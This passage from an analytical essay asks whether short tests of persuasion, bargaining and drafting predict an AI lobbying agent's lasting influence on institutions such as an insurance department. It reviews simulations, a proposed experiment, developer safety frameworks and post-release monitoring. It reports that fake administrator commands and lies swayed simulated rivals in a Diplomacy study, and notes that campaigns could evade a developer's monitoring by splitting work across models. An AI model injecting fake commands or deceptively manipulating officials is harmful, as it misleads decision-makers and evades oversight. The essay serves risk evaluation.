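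They also measured which party had the most influence. A party earned three points for a manifesto commitment that survived intact, two for one that survived in weaker form and one for a share in a compromise. The largest party won all three simulations, with 40% of the points on average. But this scoring measures preference attainment, so a party gets credit for provisions that its partners would have accepted anyway. The researchers had also told the drafting agent how much voting power each party had. In early trials, a drafter without party training favoured the moderate parties, so part of the result depended on which agent wrote the draft.

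### How far to trust a simulated institution

How well the insurers' agent does in a simulated department depends on the simulated officials, who may be too easy to persuade. Developers train chatbots to be agreeable, and Van Mulders and colleagues cite work in which models in group debates silently gave in to the majority. If simulated landlords gave in as easily, even a weak lobbyist would appear to succeed.

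Models can also be too hostile. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. An evaluator therefore can't correct for agreeableness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

Simulated people also have weaknesses that real ones lack. In one of Duffy and colleagues' experiments, a model playing Turkey had a single round of messages to win over rivals who all saw it as an enemy. The rivals were all copies of one small model. Inserting a fake administrator's command worked 31% of the time and lying worked 11% of the time, while appeals to reason and fairness achieved very little. A real deputy commissioner would probably forward such a command to the department's lawyer instead of obeying it.

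Using models to judge other models creates a further problem. GPT-4o-mini helped to detect lies in the Hierarchical Game, in which GPT-4o was a player, so its judgements might have been biased towards a related model. In Digital Pantheon, no human checked the model's labels. In Li and colleagues' study, however, model judges agreed with experts more closely than paid online workers did. Evaluators therefore have to check how reliable model judges are for each task.

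Diplomacy largely avoids the problem, since anyone can count supply centres, but its rules are fixed. Robert Moses gained much of his power by rewriting the rules of his own offices. A Diplomacy player can't redefine a supply centre, sue over a lost one or get the game postponed until a friendlier opponent takes over. The game also has no outside events, such as a burst pipe or a governor's resignation, unless the designer adds them and decides how often they occur.

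Researchers often check their simulations only by judging whether the behaviour looks realistic. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate societies. According to Le and colleagues' summary, 15 of these relied on this check alone. Language models are very good at producing text that looks realistic, so the check rules out very little. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for such audits before researchers draw conclusions. Given how much one prompt changed Devstral-Small's results, an evaluator should at least reword the instructions and see whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

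Some designers make limited claims about their tests. *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark for trade negotiations, describes its scope as "bounded, non-predictive". That is reasonable for a research tool, but it leaves open what a high score would mean for a real negotiation.

### An experiment on separability

A long simulation could still show whether skills combine by simple addition, even if it can't predict success in a real department. The evaluator would build the lobbying agent from three models, one to persuade, one to bargain and one to draft, and let them share a record of the campaign. The experiment could then run as follows:

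1. Score several models on short tests of persuasion, bargaining and drafting, and choose a strong and a weak model for each job.
2. Run a simulated two-year campaign many times with a team of three weak models, and many times with no agent at all. The second set gives the chance that the rule would have changed anyway.
3. Replace one weak model at a time with a strong one, then replace two, then all three.
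4. Repeat the campaigns with twenty friendly officials at the start and with none.
5. Repeat them with the same actions in a different order, for example circulating the draft before or after the committee's chair backs it.
6. Use the single replacements to predict how the stronger teams will do, and compare the predictions with the results.

Suppose the weak team changes the rule in 10% of campaigns. A strong persuader raises this to 20%, a strong negotiator to 15% and a strong drafter to 25%. The rate the evaluator should expect from the three strong models together depends on the scale used to add their effects.

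| Assumption | Predicted success with three strong models |
|---|---|
| Each model adds percentage points | 40% |
| Each model adds to the log of the odds | 54% |
| Each model multiplies the success rate | 75% |

If the strong team succeeds 54% of the time, the skills interact on the first scale and are additive on the second. The evaluator should therefore choose a scale before seeing the results. If the strong persuader helped a team that drafts well but harmed one that drafts badly, the skills would not be separable on any scale. Adding a medium model for two of the jobs would also let the evaluator test for double cancellation.

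Telling 40% from 54% would take about 410 campaigns for each of the five teams in that comparison, or 2,050 in total. No one could run that many real campaigns. In Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, a game of Diplomacy cost about $0.75 to $12.50, depending on the model, so at those prices 2,050 simulated campaigns would cost roughly $1,500 to $26,000. A detailed insurance department would probably cost more to simulate.

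Fixing the order in the fifth step takes away the agent's choice of when to act, so the evaluator should also run campaigns in which the agent chooses. If the agent usually picks the better order, a timing test might be worth adding to the other three. Duffy and colleagues' software lets researchers replay one moment in a game up to 120 times under different conditions, so an evaluator could try the moves that a recorded campaign leaves out.

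Splitting the agent into three could itself create an interaction. The persuader might contradict what the negotiator has just promised, and a stronger model might do so more convincingly. The evaluator could measure this by comparing a team of three copies of one model with a single copy doing all three jobs.

Existing studies contain several pieces of this experiment.

| Study | Closest part | Main gap |
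|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Scores planning separately, then runs a long game with and without messages | Compares whole models instead of swapping one skill |
| Duffy and colleagues | Replays the same moment under different conditions | No separate scores for bargaining or drafting |
| Seyedin and colleagues | Puts one model in charge of another model's copies | Only 6 of 30 possible pairings, with two runs each |
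| Le and colleagues | Checks predictions against real policy records | No agent tries to change the outcome |
| Van Mulders and colleagues | Compares a negotiated text with a real agreement | One case, and no swapping of skills |

None of the five gives otherwise identical agents different starting contacts, or moves the same action to an earlier or later date to see what changes. These two comparisons bear most directly on the dispute over component tests, and both would be easy to add to an existing game. For instance, a Diplomacy player could start with two allies or none, and could offer the same alliance in 1903 or 1908.

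It would be harder to show that the result applies to a real insurance department. The evaluator could first check whether the simulated department reproduces decisions that real departments made after the models' training ended, and then repeat the experiment in a second simulation built by someone else. If skills added up in one simulation and interacted in the other, the finding would reflect how the simulations were built. The evaluator could also replace the simulated deputy commissioner with a former regulator in a few dozen campaigns, although few former regulators would want to spend that much time on it.

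## What high and low scores allow an evaluator to conclude

Until someone runs such an experiment, evaluators have to make decisions with the scores they have. They might conclude from a low score that institutional influence is not achievable, or from a high score that it is, but both conclusions require assumptions that they can't check with the test.

### When a low score rules influence out

Suppose the insurers' agent scores badly on persuasion, and an evaluator concludes that it couldn't change the vacancy rule. That conclusion follows only if the campaign needs persuasion, nothing can replace the agent's own skill, and the test brought out the agent's full ability. The table gives, for each of the agent's skills, some cases in which the campaign could do without it.

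| Skill | When the campaign doesn't need it | What could replace the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Legal drafting | The department copies another state's definition | The association's lawyer, a second model or the department's own software |
| Negotiation | The landlords don't object, or officials ignore them | A human negotiator |
| Persuasion | Officials already want thirty days | A hired lobbyist, or many more attempts |

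An agent can still have influence when someone else supplies a skill it lacks. For example, a lobbyist might do the talking in a campaign that changes a rule. The agent still influenced the change if the campaign would have failed without the agent's research into who controls the rule's wording.

An agent can also make up for low skill by making more attempts. An agent with a 2% chance of success per attempt that tries in all fifty states has a 64% chance of changing at least one rule. An agent with a 10% chance that tries in five states has a 41% chance. These figures assume the attempts are independent, which is plausible when each one goes to a different state's department but not when they all go to the same official.

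It is hard to verify that a test has measured an agent's full ability, because an agent that fails might have passed with better instructions, as Devstral-Small's Diplomacy results suggest. If an evaluator is 90% sure of each of the three conditions, and the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is only 73%.

A low score is also stronger evidence about users who can't afford other help. The association can hire a lobbyist to replace a weak agent, but a homeowner with no money can't. CSIS recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model, which would help separate these cases.

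### When a high score puts influence within reach

Suppose an agent has perfect scores on all three component tests and never fails at those steps in the real campaign. It still needs to find out who decides, get a meeting, have a policy window and prevent repeal. Suppose the chance of a window is 49%, as in the earlier example, and the chance of both finding out who decides and preventing repeal is 60%. If these two chances are independent, the chance that the agent gets a window and manages both steps is about 29%.

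| Client | Chance of a meeting | Chance of a lasting rule change |
|---|---|---|
| New association | 20% | 6% |
| Old association | 90% | 26% |

The perfect agent would usually fail for either client. But if the new association tried in fifty similar states, it could expect to succeed in about three. An evaluator therefore can't interpret a high score without knowing who will use the agent and how many places they can try it in.

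### How developers and regulators treat manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list of risks earlier that year (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*). Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level if interacting with it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, adding to expected harm on a severe scale. The company calls the level exploratory.

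Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" on its models. A model that crosses an alert threshold gets a closer assessment, which may lead to new safeguards. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says the company's manipulation tests, including those on Gemini 3 Pro, are based on the human studies by Akbulut and colleagues. King calls the materials a validated toolkit for measuring manipulation in the real world, but cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

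Using a high score to trigger further investigation is sensible, but the treatment of low scores is more questionable. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind defines critical levels as the minimal capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm, and it treats the risk from a model below all of these levels as acceptable. For manipulation, this assumes that a model must be skilled at manipulating people to cause severe harm. A popular assistant with a slight bias could affect many officials without being unusually manipulative, and the framework considers the scale of deployment mainly for models that have already reached a critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, also criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

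The level covers effects on people who interact with the model, not long-run influence over institutions, such as lasting changes to rules or appointments. King writes that the company will next study how agentic capabilities affect manipulation. That work may bring the tests closer to a campaign like the insurers'.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, which The Decoder lists as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI decided that persuasion, which the previous version had tracked, did not meet these criteria. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI planned instead to restrict the use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and to monitor for misuse.

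In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argued that this doesn't excuse OpenAI. He pointed out that the old framework's highest threshold described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI can reasonably argue that a company can't enforce a threshold nobody can measure. But requiring a danger to be measurable also excludes institutional influence, however serious, because the tests for it are poor. The 2025 framework doesn't cover such influence.

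In 2026, OpenAI covered manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law. It lists influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. However, OpenAI describes its approach to these risks as exploratory, sets no capability levels for them, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

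For its other risks, OpenAI treats a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also accepts that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish that a model has it. These rules are sound, but they can't guide a decision about manipulation while that risk has no levels for a model to reach. The 2026 definition would cover a long campaign to subvert elections, but probably not an agent patiently and lawfully getting insurance rules rewritten.

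The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering institutional influence. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it must always assess harmful manipulation. The European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying law on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The code, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines manipulation to include targeting large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", who might include a deputy commissioner. It also lists long-horizon planning, access to tools and the number of users as possible sources of risk, so a company could take an assistant's position into account. But the definition doesn't mention lasting changes to rules or appointments, so the code covers long-run influence only in part and by implication.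 The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) calls the wording on democratic processes and manipulation too vague to capture the risks to elections and civic participation.

Companies that sign the code must define measurable levels of manipulation capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's public document defines no such levels, though it is a summary and the full version may. The code also requires "external validity", meaning that test results should be a usable guide to how a model behaves outside the test. But it suggests that a company might show this by documenting how varied the test is and how it differs from real conditions. A persuasion test might meet that standard without anyone checking whether its scores predict influence.

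### Early warnings, false alarms and false reassurance

Component tests are still worth running, partly because they are cheap. A persuasion trial with 500 people, each taking twenty minutes at the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid, would cost about £2,000 in participants' pay. Evaluators can repeat the trial for every model, with the same questions and a new control group, to see whether models are becoming more persuasive. They also get the result before release, when a developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back.

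An evaluator who wants warning before a model reaches a dangerous level should set the alert below that level. If scores have risen by up to 8 points between assessments, and a poor choice of prompt could hide another 5, the alert should be at least 13 points lower. The EU code similarly calls for a safety margin that allows for later improvements and for tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability.

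Evaluators go wrong when they treat the alert as a forecast. In an invented example, 200 of 2,000 AI agent deployments have good access to officials. Half of the deployments with good access score highly on component tests, as do half of those without it. A high score doubles the chance of changing a policy, while good access multiplies it by twenty.

| Agents | Deployments | Chance of success | Successes |
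|---|---|---|---|
| High score, good access | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| High score, poor access | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| Low score, good access | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Low score, poor access | 900 | 1% | 9 |

An evaluator who flagged every high scorer would catch 58 of the 87 successes. Low scores would give false reassurance about the agents behind the other 29, a third of the total, mostly agents whose position makes up for ordinary skill. Of the 1,000 flagged agents, 942 would have changed nothing, mostly because they couldn't reach anyone with the power to make decisions. These false alarms could lead developers to restrict useful models, or lead people to ignore later warnings.

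The test in this example has some predictive value, since high scorers succeed twice as often as low scorers. It would be more useful if access mattered less, or if evaluators knew which agents had access. Evaluators can't know this in advance for models released to the public, because the same model will be used by a lone homeowner, an old trade association and the insurance department.

### Monitoring, records and limits on roles

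After release, developers can watch how people use a model, how long their campaigns last and sometimes how far they spread. For instance, OpenAI's first report on influence operations rated each operation's reach, which no test before release could have done. The EU code requires this kind of monitoring and suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, incident reports and privacy-protecting logs. In July 2026 the Commission's AI Office discussed with companies how such information could complement earlier tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

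However, the insurers' campaign of letters, meeting notes and redrafts would look like ordinary office work to a developer. The insurers could also divide the work among several companies' models, or run an openly available model on their own computers, where no developer could see it. Even if monitoring revealed the campaign, the department might already have adopted the rule.

The institution's own records give more direct evidence of long-run influence. For each clause in a new rule, the insurance department could record who supplied the text, whether an AI system helped write or assess it, and what officials asked that system to do. CSIS recommends that agencies buying advanced AI systems require audit logs, incident reports and repeated evaluations. In Kingsland, individual clauses could be traced to ChatGPT only because a journalist requested the chat logs after the council had acted.

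With comparable routine records from fifty states, researchers could also find out whether component tests work by checking whether clauses suggested by higher-scoring models reached the final rule more often and were still there two years later. The comparison could mislead, since busy departments may use AI more and also scrutinise drafts less. Records also miss whatever officials don't know or won't admit. The department can't tell whether the landlords used AI to write their comments, and the councillor in Porto Alegre didn't disclose that he had used ChatGPT until his law had passed.

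An advantage of limiting the roles AI systems hold is that no one has to measure influence. The department could use one company's model to draft a rule and another's to summarise public comments on it, so that a single bias couldn't affect both. It could also require a named person to answer for every claim a lobbying agent makes. If OpenAI could enforce its restriction on lobbying, the insurers couldn't use its models for the campaign, whatever those models scored.

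In the example of 2,000 deployments, taking good access away from the 200 agents that have it would prevent 57 successes. Withholding all 1,000 high scorers would prevent at most 58, and fewer if their users switched to another model. Limiting roles would prevent about as many successes while affecting a fifth as many deployments, but this result depends on the invented assumption that access matters ten times as much as skill.

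Such limits have drawbacks. A ban on AI lobbying would hurt a tenants' group that can't afford a human lobbyist more than it would hurt the insurers. Limits can also have little effect in practice. Kingsland's council had the final say throughout and still passed a flawed ordinance. An official who has to approve forty AI-drafted clauses in an afternoon may also miss flaws. The department could test this by planting errors in a few drafts and counting how many its staff catch.
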